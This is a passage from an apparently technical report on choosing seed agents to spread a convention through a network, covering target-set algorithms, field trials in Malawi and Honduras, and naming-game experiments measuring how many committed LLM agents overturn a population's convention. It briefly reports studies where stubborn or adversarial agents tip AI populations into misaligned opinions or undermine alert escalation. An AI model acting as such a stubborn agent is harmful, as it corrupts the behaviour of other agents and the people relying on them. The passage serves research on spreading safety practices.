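
Cordasco and colleagues build a target set by deciding which agents can adopt late. Their method removes agents one at a time, using the first of these rules that applies.

1. If an agent needs no more adopters, remove it and lower each remaining neighbour's threshold by one.
2. If an agent has fewer neighbours left than it needs, make it a seed, remove it and lower each remaining neighbour's threshold by one.
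3. Otherwise, remove the agent with the largest value of k/(δ(δ + 1)), where k is the number of adopters it still needs and δ is the number of neighbours it has left. Leave the other thresholds unchanged.

An agent removed under the third rule still has enough neighbours left to convert it once they have all adopted, so the final seeds always reach everyone. The formula favours agents that have few neighbours to influence and need most of those neighbours to adopt before they will.

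In the six-agent network, every agent starts with k = 2 and δ = 3, so the first choice is a tie. One possible run goes as follows.

| Agent removed | Reason | Seed? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Tie for the largest value, 2/12 | No |
| A2 | Tie for the largest value, 2/6 | No |
| A3 | Needs two adopters, has one neighbour left | Yes |
| B1 | Tie for the largest value, 2/6 | No |
| B2 | Needs two adopters, has one neighbour left | Yes |
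| B3 | Needs no more adopters | No |

The result is A3 and B2, one of the six smallest target sets.

Cordasco and colleagues prove that the method always finds a smallest target set on trees, rings and networks where everyone observes everyone. On any connected network of at least three agents, the size of the set it finds stays within a version of the random-order limit that is never higher than the one above. They tested the method on 14 social networks, the largest with over a million YouTube users. In each test, everyone had the same threshold, between one and ten, capped at their degree. The method found smaller target sets than three competing methods on all 14 networks.

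These results are now mainly of historical interest. When Raghavan and Zhang let the cost of seeds vary, solutions from the best heuristic they tested cost about five and a half times as much as those from branch and cut, and a version of Cordasco and colleagues' method did even worse. Their method is still a quick way to get a first seed set, especially when all seeds cost the same.

### Improving a first answer

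Some seeds chosen early become unnecessary once later ones are added. Doerr, Krejca and Vu (2024), in *Superior Genetic Algorithms for the Target Set Selection Problem*, check the seeds from least to most connected and remove each one that the cascade does not need. They combine this step with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by mixing the best ones.

Each candidate in their algorithm assigns every agent a number between 0 and 1. To turn a candidate into a seed set, the algorithm multiplies each agent's number by its degree, seeds the unconverted agent with the highest product, runs the cascade, and repeats until everyone has adopted. The numbers allow the algorithm to depart from a ranking by degree when that ranking would put too many seeds in one part of the network. On almost all the hard test networks, the combination found smaller target sets than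 earlier genetic and ant-colony methods, one of which used a neural network.

Pereira and colleagues instead solve the integer program with fractional values allowed and the loop conditions removed, then seed agents in decreasing order of s until the cascade reaches everyone. After dropping unnecessary seeds, they remove one seed at a time, keep the rest, and use the solver to find the cheapest way to complete the set. This can replace one expensive seed with several cheap ones, which dropping seeds alone cannot do.

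### Random networks

The seeder can also compare a result with the seed set needed in a random network of the same size. Cordasco and colleagues generated random networks of 30 to 50 agents, giving every pair the same chance of a link and each agent a random threshold between one and its degree. Their heuristic came close to the exact minimum and sometimes matched it.

For larger random networks with a threshold of two, we can estimate how many randomly chosen seeds would be enough. Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that any two are linked, and s the number of seeds. Suppose the adopters reveal their behaviour one at a time. After x of them have done so, another agent has observed at least two with a probability of about (xp)²/2, so there are about s + n(xp)²/2 adopters in total. The cascade stops if this total is no more than x, because no adopter is then left to reveal anything.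 To keep going, s must stay above x − n(xp)²/2, which is largest at x = 1/(np²), where it equals

1/(2np²).

In a network of 10,000 agents with ten neighbours on average, p is about 0.001 and the formula gives 50, so slightly more than 50 random seeds should convert nearly everyone. About five agents have fewer than two neighbours and must also be seeds. Adding them gives a target set of probably not much more than 55 agents, and careful selection may find a smaller one. The random-order limit for the same network is about 2,000, so it can be far above the minimum when thresholds are low.

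If every agent has exactly ten neighbours and adopts the convention only after six of them have, counting links shows that a network of 10,000 agents needs at least 1,667 seeds to reach full adoption.

### Signs of a bad seed set

A seed set much larger than the best lower limit is a reason to keep searching. If a heuristic returns 40 seeds for the 100 agents with a threshold of six, a set of 17 might exist. But the limit may also be far below the size of the smallest possible set, as with the 100 agents that all observe one another.

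A seed set is too large if the cascade still reaches everyone after the seeder removes a seed. But a set with no unnecessary seed may still not be the smallest possible. In the 13-agent hierarchy, removing any seed from the set of five workers stops the cascade from reaching everyone, yet seeding just three managers would also reach everyone.

A small seed set can also be fragile. In the 20-agent strip, where each agent needs two adopters, seeding agents 7 and 8 converts everyone. But if agent 12 refuses, agent 13 observes only one adopter, and the convention never reaches agents 13 to 20. Seeding agents 1, 2, 19 and 20 uses twice as many seeds, but if any one unseeded agent refuses, all the others still adopt. To test for this weakness, the seeder can rerun the cascade once for each unseeded agent, with that agent refusing. For 1,000 agents this takes at most 1,000 quick simulations.

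The four seeds also convert the strip in eight rounds instead of twelve. If a safety convention must be in place by a certain date, the seeder can add a limit on the number of rounds to the problem. *Latency-Bounded Target Set Selection in Social Networks* (Cicalese, Cordasco and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest seed set that meets such a limit on a tree, in time proportional to the size of the tree.

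## Choosing seeds when the network is only partly known

The methods for computing seed sets assume that the network map and the thresholds are exact. In practice both contain errors, and these errors often harm the smallest seed sets most.

### One missing link

Suppose eight agents form a chain like the earlier 20-agent strip, where each agent observes the two nearest on either side and needs two adopting neighbours before it adopts. Seeding agents 1 and 2 converts the rest in order. Now suppose agents 4 and 5 don't actually observe each other. Agent 5 then sees only one adopter, agent 3, and agent 6 also sees only one, agent 4, so the cascade stops with four adopters instead of eight.

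The chain has 13 links, and the cascade needs all of them except the one between the two seeds. If each mapped link is real with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 are real is 0.95^12, or 54 percent. For a chain of 20 agents, it is 16 percent. A wrong threshold can also stop the cascade. If agent 5 needs three adopters, the cascade again stops at agent 4. As in the strip, seeding both ends (agents 1, 2, 7 and 8) protects the cascade against any single wrong link or threshold.

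Matthew Jackson and Evan Storms, in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), note that adding or removing a single link can change the best seed set completely. But a faulty map can still help. *Measuring the value of accurate link prediction for network seeding* (2017) reports simulations in which the planner chose seeds on a map with some real links deleted and about as many false ones added, and the cascade then ran on the true network. In one network of 300 people with a threshold of 0.4, the planner's 39 seeds reliably beat random ones until about 45 percent of the real links were missing. With a threshold of 0.8, the planner used 191 seeds and still converted almost everyone when 40 percent of the real links were missing. Accuracy mattered most at a threshold of 0.2, where the planner had only seven seeds.

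The planner in these simulations chose seeds that brought many neighbours closer to their thresholds. The ordinary greedy method, which counts only new adopters, was less reliable. In a network with larger communities and thresholds of 0.6 or more, the greedy seeds did worse than randomly chosen seeds because the method relied on links that did not exist.

### Random seeds and a few more

A seeder with a poor map of the network can ignore it and choose more seeds at random. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) analyse this option in *Just a Few Seeds More*, using a model in which each newly informed person has one chance to inform each contact and succeeds with probability c. Suppose c is 1/2 and one hub is linked to a very large number of people who have no other links. Seeding the hub informs half of them on average. A random seed is almost certainly not the hub, but it informs the hub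 half the time. Five random seeds inform the hub with probability 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97 percent, so on average they reach nearly as many people as seeding the hub does.

Their theorem for random networks compares random seeding with a planner who knows in advance which conversations will succeed. Let d be the average number of contacts. If cd is greater than 1, random seeding needs only a few extra seeds to match this planner in a large network. If cd is at most 1, even the planner reaches only a share of the population that shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The condition cd > 1 is the earlier test of whether each adopter produces more than one new adopter on average. In simulations with 1,000 people and cd = 1.5, seven random seeds did about 95 percent as well as the planner's five.

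Random seeding is slower, however. In Indian village networks, it needed up to about 15 extra seeds to match the spread from well-placed seeds over the first one or two rounds, but fewer than nine extra over three or more rounds.

The theorem assumes that one contact can be enough to convert an agent, and Akbarpour and colleagues warn that random seeding performs poorly when agents need several. The abstract of the version published in 2025 also limits the result to the one-contact model. In a chain of 1,000 agents built like the one above, for example, two adjacent seeds convert everyone if the map is right. Two random seeds convert someone only if some agent observes both, which is true of 0.8 percent of pairs. Even 20 random seeds have only about an 80 percent chance of starting a cascade.

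Random seeding may still work if enough agents have a threshold of one. This is plausible on Moltbook, where the median agent in Holtz's data had replied to only one other. Seed placement also matters less if agents hear about the convention from other sources. *Network hubs cease to be influential* (Rossman and Fisher, 2021) reports that low levels of advertising are enough to remove the advantage of hubs.

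### Asking sampled agents for their contacts

A seeder can find well-placed seeds without a full map of the network by picking an agent at random, reading its log to see which agents it observes, and seeding one of them. An agent with 100 observers appears in 100 logs, so it is much more likely to be chosen than an agent with one observer. Seeding one of the random agent's observers would instead tend to select agents that observe many others.

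*Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) adds a step. The seeder collects one contact from each sampled agent and seeds only the contacts with the most links. In simulations with fractional thresholds, where well-connected agents need several adopting contacts before they adopt, this beat seeding the contacts at random, even when the random method had 50 percent more seeds. It did best in networks with large hubs, but the simulations don't guarantee that it will work in a particular network. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) proves a guarantee for a method that looks up only a limited part of the network, but its model assumes that one adopting contact can be enough to make an agent adopt.

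### Seeds with a common observer

If agents need two adopting neighbours, the seeder can pick one agent at random and seed two of the agents that agent observes. This is certain to convert the sampled agent if its log is right and its threshold is two. In the chain of 1,000, this method converts everyone after the seeder reads only one log. In the network of six agents from two firms, it converts everyone with probability 2/3, compared with 2/5 for a random pair, and fails only when both seeds come from the sampled agent's own firm.

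The method is designed for thresholds above one, but it guarantees only the first adoption. A seeder who knows more of the network can look for groups whose members end up behaving alike. Jackson and Storms used such groups to choose seeds in simulated networks and reached about 80 percent of the best possible spread, while random seeding reached about 50 percent. In the simulations with limited information, however, seeding well-connected contacts generally spread the behaviour further than clustered seeds did.

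### Planning for the worst thresholds

A seeder who is unsure of the thresholds can look for seeds that work under all the plausible ones. *Robust Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2016) takes a list of possible influence models and, for each one, calculates the ratio of a seed set's spread to the best possible spread under that model. The goal is to choose the seed set whose lowest ratio is as high as possible. If the seeder is allowed enough extra seeds, an efficient method achieves at least 63 percent of the best worst-case ratio. The proof assumes diminishing returns, so it does not cover agents with a fixed threshold of two.

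If each threshold is a fixed number of adopting neighbours, the seeder can compute a target set using only confirmed links and each agent's highest plausible threshold. The same seeds will still work if there are more links or the thresholds are lower, because neither change can prevent an adoption. If thresholds are fractions of an agent's neighbours, unconfirmed neighbours may raise the number of adopters the agent needs, so the seeder should calculate that number from the most neighbours the agent might have.

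This guarantee covers thresholds of any size, but it can require many more seeds. If the agents in the chain of eight might need either two or three adopters, seeding agents 1, 4, 5 and 8 converts everyone in both cases. Two seeds would be enough if every threshold were two.

### Seeding in stages

When the missing link between agents 4 and 5 stopped the cascade, the seeder could have added agent 5 as a third seed. Agent 6 would then have seen two adopters and adopted, and agents 7 and 8 would have followed. This uses one fewer seed than seeding both ends, and the seeder doesn't have to know in advance which link is wrong.

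Most seeding methods convert all the seeds at the start. *Probing Limits of Information Spread with Sequential Seeding* (2018) studies starting with some seeds and adding more whenever the spread stops. In the threshold model, waiting never reduces the final number of adopters, whatever the thresholds. Suppose the seeder works down a ranked list and skips any agent that has already adopted. Timing does not affect who ends up adopting, so this converts everyone that seeding the whole list at once would have converted, and each skipped agent frees a seed to use elsewhere. The argument assumes that no agent abandons the convention while the seeder waits.

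Too small a stage can be misleading. If every threshold is two, a single seed converts nobody even when the map is perfect, and a seeder might wrongly conclude that the convention can't spread. Each stage should be large enough to convert some agents according to the measured adoption curves. If a stage that large converts nobody, the seeder has reason to suspect the curves or the map.

### Pit planting in Malawi

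In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) report a rare field test of seeding theories, which they ran in 200 Malawian villages. They worked with the agriculture ministry to promote pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. Hardly anyone in the villages used the method. Government advisers trained two seed farmers in every village, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing those farmers.

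In one group, the advisers chose the farmers as they normally would. In the others, the researchers simulated the spread in each village and picked the pair of farmers that did best. For one of these groups, they assumed that most farmers need one informed contact. This usually gave one central farmer and one nearer the edge, since one central seed is enough to reach the centre. For another group, they assumed a threshold of about two, which usually gave two central farmers with contacts in common. For the last group, they also assumed a threshold of about two, but guessed the links from how close together people lived.

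| Basis for choosing the two seeds | Villages with a new adopter, year 2 | Year 3 | Adoption rate, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' judgement | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Threshold of about one | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Threshold of about two | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Threshold of about two, links guessed from distance | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The figures exclude the seeds. For the last three groups, each figure is the advisers' average plus the estimated effect. Year 3 covers only 141 villages.

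Choosing seeds for a threshold of two clearly made pit planting more likely to spread at all than letting the advisers choose. Whether it beat choosing seeds for a threshold of one is less clear, because the differences between those two groups were not statistically significant. By year 3, the differences in adoption rates weren't significant either. The trial had no group with random seeds, so it can't show how many extra random seeds would have done as well.

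Beaman and colleagues tested the need for two contacts more directly. They compared farmers whose contacts had been trained with farmers in other villages whose contacts held similar positions but were untrained. In the first year, having two trained contacts instead of none raised a farmer's chance of knowing about pit planting by 8.4 percentage points, while having only one made almost no difference. In the second year, two trained contacts raised adoption by 3.9 points and one raised it by 1.2, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The evidence for a threshold of two is stronger for learning about pit planting than for adopting it.

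The number of villages with no adoption is also evidence for thresholds above one. Simulations that assumed one informed contact was enough predicted some adoption by year 2 in 85 percent of the villages where advisers chose the seeds, twice the actual share. But Beaman and colleagues concede that it is hard to rule out other reasons why two central farmers might work better.

They also explain why farmers might have such thresholds. Learning takes effort, and a farmer may not bother to learn a new method until enough neighbours know it to give a reliable picture of its benefits. Thresholds should then be higher when each neighbour's experience is less informative.

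Mapping every village was expensive. In further simulations on the same networks, asking roughly seven farmers whom they discuss farming with was enough to get 84 to 90 percent of the benefit of the best seeds.

### Health education in Honduras

In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) compared targeted seeds with random ones in a trial of 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and the care of young children. The share of households they visited in each village ranged from none to all. In half the villages the researchers chose households at random, and in the other half they chose random social contacts of randomly chosen households.

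Two years after the first survey, the researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices in all households, including those that health workers had not visited. For 34 of these outcomes, choosing contacts achieved the same result with detectably fewer households, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. After adjusting for the visits that households actually received, the method was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but by only 2.9 points on average. Choosing contacts therefore helped, but often less than modestly increasing the number of random seeds would.

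In the trial, knowledge also spread more easily than practices, but practices benefited more from seeding a larger share of households. We would expect this if people can learn a fact from one contact but need several before they change what they do. A seeder should therefore not assume that a convention will spread as easily as news about it.

### From villages to agents

Beaman and colleagues had to infer the threshold from what happened in the Malawi villages over two or three years, but someone seeding AI agents can estimate it beforehand by querying an agent hundreds of times. If one adopting neighbour is often enough, adding a few random seeds may take less work than mapping the network better. If agents need two or more, the seeder should choose seeds that the same agents observe, as in Malawi.

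An operator with complete logs does not need to sample contacts among its own agents. Sampling is more useful when the network spans several operators, because the seeder may have to persuade each operator to share even a single log.

AI agents may also be more dependable seeds than the Malawian farmers, of whom only about 30 percent used pit planting in the first year after training. An operator can at least instruct an agent to follow a convention every time, so the low adoption rates in Malawi may understate how far reliable seeds could spread it.

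But a complete map of agents can go out of date much faster than a map of a village. If 2 percent of the links in the chain of eight disappeared each day, there would be only an 18 percent chance that all 12 necessary links lasted a week. Moltbook's contacts probably change even faster, because many of its agents fall silent within weeks. A seeder there should prefer seed sets that can still spread the convention when several links are missing.

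Staged seeding suits these conditions because a round that takes a planting season in a village may take hours among agents. The seeder can update the map between rounds and avoid seeding agents that have left.

A model update may also change the thresholds of every agent running on that model at once, so planning for one or two wrong thresholds is not enough. He and Kempe's approach suits this problem because the seeder can list a few scenarios, such as the current model, its likely successor and a version with more sceptical instructions, and look for seeds that do well in all of them. If an update arrives between stages, the seeder should remeasure the adoption curves before adding more seeds.

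## How many seeds agent populations need, and where

Since 2025, researchers have measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention in a population of language-model agents. Most experiments use the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each tries to pick the same word as its partner. The number ranges from a handful to nearly the whole population, depending on the model, the two competing conventions and where the committed agents are in the network.

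### The naming game

Luc Steels introduced the game in 1995 to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without anyone imposing it. In the standard version, a randomly chosen speaker says a word from its list to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer already has the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Groups that follow this rule end up with a single word, even though each agent responds only to its current partner.

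Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models. Both agents choose at the same time from a short list, and each gains 100 points for a match or loses 50 for a mismatch. The prompt lists the agent's last five rounds and does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

In a threshold model, an agent sees all its neighbours at once and keeps the new convention once it adopts it. In the naming game, it meets one partner at a time, remembers only the last few, and may return to the old word after meeting several partners who use it. Seeds in the naming game must therefore be committed agents, which use the new word in every round.

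The two words pay the same, so by Morris's formula an agent should switch only when at least half of those it meets use the new one. A much smaller group can still win because each agent sees only a small sample. Suppose every uncommitted agent uses the word that most of its last five partners used, in a well-mixed population (one where every agent can meet every other). Let p be the committed share and y the share of all agents that use the new word. The chance that at least three of five partners used it is 10y³ − 15y⁴ + 6y⁵, so the population settles where

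y = p + (1 − p)(10y³ − 15y⁴ + 6y⁵).

The new word stalls at about 23 percent when 16 percent of agents are committed, but takes over at 17 percent, where the only solution is y = 1. The critical mass is therefore about 16.5 percent. If agents remember only three partners, the critical mass falls to 11 percent, because committed agents are more likely to fill most of a short memory by chance.

Payoffs can matter even more. In the origin-record example, where the new convention pays 3 and the old one 2, an agent switches when two of its last five partners have adopted the new one, and the critical mass is only about 3 percent. Experiments where the competing words pay the same may therefore overstate how many seeds a more rewarding convention needs.

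### Groups of 24

Ashery and colleagues first let groups of 24 agents choose among ten letters, with no committed agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and groups of every model settled on a single letter. All but the oldest model did so within 15 rounds, with each agent playing an average of twice per round.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others. Llama-3.1 agents with empty memories picked M over Q 50.8 percent of the time, which is no detectable preference, yet M became the convention in all 40 runs. The preference appeared only once agents had earlier rounds in memory. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

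They then filled every agent's memory with one letter and added agents committed to the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

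The zero means Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Some of the spread comes from the set-up. The 2 percent figure is based on three runs of the only model that had a memory of three rounds instead of five. In a group of 24, one agent is 4 percent of the population.

The usual benchmark for people is 25 percent, from an experiment on naming conventions that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. Ashery and colleagues also cite theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 percent and field observations as low as 0.3 percent. Claude's result is close to the human benchmark, but 25 percent is not a safe rule for other models.

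Before deciding how many agents to seed, a seeder should find out which convention the model favours. If agents already lean towards checking origin records, a few seeds may be enough, but if they lean the other way, the seeder might have to convert most of them. One test is to start a group of agents with empty memories and see which practice they settle on, though the result can depend on the group's size.

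### Why small tests mislead

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose between two words, such as "man" and "woman". With two words and at most five remembered rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 respond to each memory. They could then simulate thousands of agents by looking up the responses instead of querying the models.

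The winner is easier to predict in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", "African" won in 60 percent of groups of three, 72 percent of groups of ten, 98 percent of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Group size could also change which word was more likely to win. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". A live test with twenty or thirty agents can therefore favour a convention that would never win in a large population.

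The critical mass also settles to a fixed value as populations grow, according to *Indirect tipping* (2026). Results for 10,000 agents should therefore be a better guide to large deployments than results for 24.

### Hubs need the fewest seeds

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recorded responses for 10,000 agents placed on networks. In the network with the most unequal link counts, agents have between 4 and 100 links, averaging 8.6, and about half have only four or five. In a second network, agents have nearly equal numbers of links, averaging 4.8. All links are mutual.

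They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, with each word in turn as the established convention, which made 88 cases. In each case they committed the best-connected agents, random agents or the least-connected agents, and looked for the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median share over all cases, converted to a number of agents.

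| Position of the committed agents | Unequal network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 260 (2.6%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Random | 1,600 (16.0%) | 1,280 (12.8%) |
| Low-degree agents | 3,490 (34.9%) | 1,540 (15.4%) |

Seeding hubs never took more agents than seeding at random, which never took more than seeding low-degree agents. But the results vary widely around the medians. On the unequal network, the mean for hubs is 9 percent, more than three times the median, because a few conventions are almost impossible to overturn.

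Hubs are effective because they take part in more conversations. Each step of the main simulations picks a link at random, and the two agents it connects play. An agent with 55 links, the average for the top 2.5 percent, therefore plays about 13 times as often as one with four or five.

Counting links also explains the differences between the rows of the table. Each link has two ends, one at each agent it connects. On the unequal network, the degree distribution implies that the 260 hubs hold about 16 percent of all link-ends. The 1,600 random agents hold the same share, and the 3,490 low-degree agents hold within a percentage point of it. On the nearly even network, all three groups hold about 13 percent. So the critical mass seems to depend mainly on how likely an agent's next partner is to be committed, and it takes fewer hubs to reach a given probability because each has more links.

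This pattern holds for medians over many word pairs and may not hold for every pair. It also comes from networks that link agents at random. On Moltbook, hubs interact mainly with poorly connected agents, and most observation is one-way. The closest equivalent there is the share of what agents read that was written by seeds.

### The shape of the network

Passaro and colleagues also compared four networks with committed agents placed at random. The table gives the median critical mass in percent.

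| Model | Established convention | Four links each | Nearly even | Unequal | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 28.8 |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 43.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 30.7 | 28.2 | 25.6 | 23.7 |
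| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easiest to overturn when each agent had only four partners. Someone who measured Phi-4 in a well-mixed population would plan for more than twice as many seeds as the four-partner network needs.

Llama's strong conventions followed the opposite order and were hardest to overturn when each agent had four partners. Its weak conventions were so fragile that the network made no clear difference. On the unequal network, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned six of the nine weak conventions in the comparison, and two others collapsed without any committed agents.

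QwQ's strong conventions showed no trend, and some were very hard to overturn. When agents chose between "young" and "old", overturning one established word in a well-mixed population took 99 percent of the agents, while overturning the other took 0.3 percent. Placement helps little in the first case, because even a seeder who starts with the hubs has to convert almost 98 percent of the unequal network.

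The network occasionally changed which word won when agents started with empty memories. GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always chose "she" over "he" when well-mixed, but chose "he" in 95 percent of runs when each agent had four partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

These results differ from those of Baumann and Starnini, who found that three of their four posts spread most easily on a network with large hubs. One likely reason is that their well-connected agents adopted once a smaller share of their contacts had, whereas Passaro and colleagues gave all agents of a model the same responses, whatever their position. If well-connected agents are easier to convert, random seeds may do better on unequal networks than they do in the table.

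### Clustered networks

None of these networks was built to have many triangles. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested the effect of triangles by running the cascade on two networks of 30 agents with six neighbours each. The forecast reached 67 percent of agents on average on a ring, where most of an agent's neighbours are also close to one another, but only 43 percent on a randomly rewired network. About 12 percent of agents were seeds in both cases. The gap was smaller with the Mistral model (83 against 65 percent) and with a claim about commuting times (62 against 48 percent).

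Banerjee and Moghaddas chose a borderline forecast, 36°C, for the main comparison. A much more plausible one would probably have spread through both networks, and a much less plausible one through neither. The experiment therefore shows that clustering helps when a convention is close to tipping, but not that it helps otherwise. Centola found in 2010 that a behaviour spread further among people on clustered networks too.

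Banerjee and Moghaddas summarise Wan, Riedl and Lazer's *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) as finding that clustering helps only when people almost never adopt without reinforcement and very often adopt with it.

### When repeated exposure matters more than reach

A small calculation shows why. Take two seeds with three neighbours each, and let F(m,3) be the probability that an agent with three neighbours has adopted by the time m of them have. If the seeds have no neighbours in common, six agents each see one adopter, and the seeds convert 6 × F(1,3) of them on average. If the seeds share all three neighbours, three agents each see two adopters, and the seeds convert 3 × F(2,3). Sharing is better when

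F(2,3) > 2 × F(1,3).

In other words, the second adopting neighbour must add more than the first did. The greedy method's guarantee also fails under this condition. The invented agent from earlier had F(1,3) = 0.20 and F(2,3) = 0.60, so separate neighbours give 1.2 new adopters and shared ones give 1.8. For the gun-rights post, F(1,3) was 0.82, so separate neighbours give 4.9 and shared ones give at most 3.

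The calculation covers only the first round, and later rounds usually widen the gap. In a cluster, new adopters share neighbours and can convert them together. A link into a distant part of the network exposes an agent there only once, and *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) notes that one exposure may not be enough to make it adopt.

Seeds can be both hubs and clustered, since two hubs may share dozens of neighbours. But none of these studies compared hub seeds with clustered seeds on the same network of language-model agents, so it is unclear which a seeder should prefer when it can't have both.

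### Evidence that the network hardly matters

The results in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) are much less encouraging for seeding. The study measured how eight small open models revise their confidence in a statement after hearing how confident a peer is, then simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the agents' final average confidence, which depended mainly on each model's tendency to drift toward higher or lower confidence and on how the messages were worded.

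When committed agents made up 10 percent of the population, they mainly prevented agreement rather than winning the others over. They moved the average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for Llama-3.1-8B, the share of simulations that ended in agreement fell from 100 percent to zero.

Some of this is compatible with the naming-game results. Ten percent is below the critical mass in many of Passaro and colleagues' cases, so we would expect a stalled, mixed population. Dhayalkar's agents also gained nothing by agreeing, so they had no convention to share. The simulations compared whole networks, not positions within one. The drift is still a concern, because if a model moves away from a safety practice after every exchange, whatever its partner does, better placement is unlikely to make up for it.

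### Where to put the seeds

The best positions depend on what the seeder has measured.

| What the seeder has found | Where to put the seeds |
|---|---|
| One adopting neighbour often converts an agent | Agents with many observers, and few observers in common |
| Agents rarely adopt until two or more neighbours have | Agents with the same observers, hubs if possible |
| Agents deal in pairs and can go back to the old practice | The agents that take part in the most exchanges, until seeds account for more than the critical share of exchanges |
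| Hubs are too hard to persuade | Random agents, in larger numbers |

On the unequal network, hub seeding needs about a sixth as many agents as random seeding, so it saves effort only if persuading a hub takes less than about six times the effort of persuading an average agent. On the nearly even network, the limit is a factor of two. Persuading an operator that runs many hubs may take little effort per hub.

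The seeder should also aim above the critical mass, since seeding exactly that many agents succeeds, by definition, in only about half of runs. In a large population a small margin may be enough, because the outcome is nearly certain on either side of the critical mass.

Moving the seeds may also reduce the number needed. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, let committed agents swap places with their neighbours and found that even a little movement sharply lowered the critical mass. Their agents were simple programs that followed the local majority, so someone would have to repeat the test with language models. If the result holds, an operator could rotate a few committed agents among its teams.

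### Why 260 hubs need not be the smallest target set

Passaro and colleagues compared three ways of placing seeds but did not search for the best set. They ranked agents by degree, which ignores how the chosen agents are connected to one another. In the six-agent network, those connections determined the result. A search might find a set much smaller than 260, or show that hubs are close to the best choice.

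The answer also depends on how agents respond to their neighbours. Suppose agents on the same unequal network adopt the convention permanently once two of their neighbours have adopted it. Seeding the five best-connected agents, which have nearly 100 links each, would then probably be enough. About 20 other agents are linked to at least two of the five. Most of them are also well connected, and as a group they have more links than the seeds, so the cascade grows.

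If each agent instead needs more than half its neighbours to adopt first, at least about 300 seeds are necessary, even if they are the best-connected agents. This bound comes from counting links, as in the earlier lower limits on seed sets. The smallest target set on the same network could therefore have five members or more than 300, depending on the thresholds.

For agents that can go back, a seeder can start with the hubs and drop any seed that simulations show to be unnecessary.

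### From words to safety rules

These naming-game experiments used letters or words, and Banerjee and Moghaddas used forecasts and commuting times. None of them tested a safety convention. The committed agents in the naming game also just repeated their choice without arguing for it.

The closest experiment appears to be *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), in which pairs of agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss an alert and remember their last five interactions. Always escalating real threats would be a safety convention. But the study is about how a good practice fails when adversarial agents capture a population.

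*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also studies the harmful direction. Agents that each held an acceptable opinion when tested alone switched to the opposite one under the influence of stubborn agents. In some cases, stubborn agents tipped populations of 50 or more while making up less than 10 percent of them. We can't assume that the same share would spread a safe practice through a careless population, because the two directions can differ as much as they did for QwQ's "young" and "old".

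A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could replace the two words with "refuse" and "carry out", give the agents unequal payoffs that include the loss from a failed task, and record a model's response to each of the 1,365 possible memories. They could then use those responses to simulate agents on a realistic network and measure the critical mass in both directions.

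## Preparing an agent to act as a seed

A seeder who has chosen which agents to convert must also decide how those agents should behave towards their neighbours. In a threshold model, a seed affects its neighbours only by counting as one more adopter. But an AI agent that refuses an instruction that lacks an origin record can also explain why, and the explanation may persuade a neighbour that would have ignored a silent refusal.

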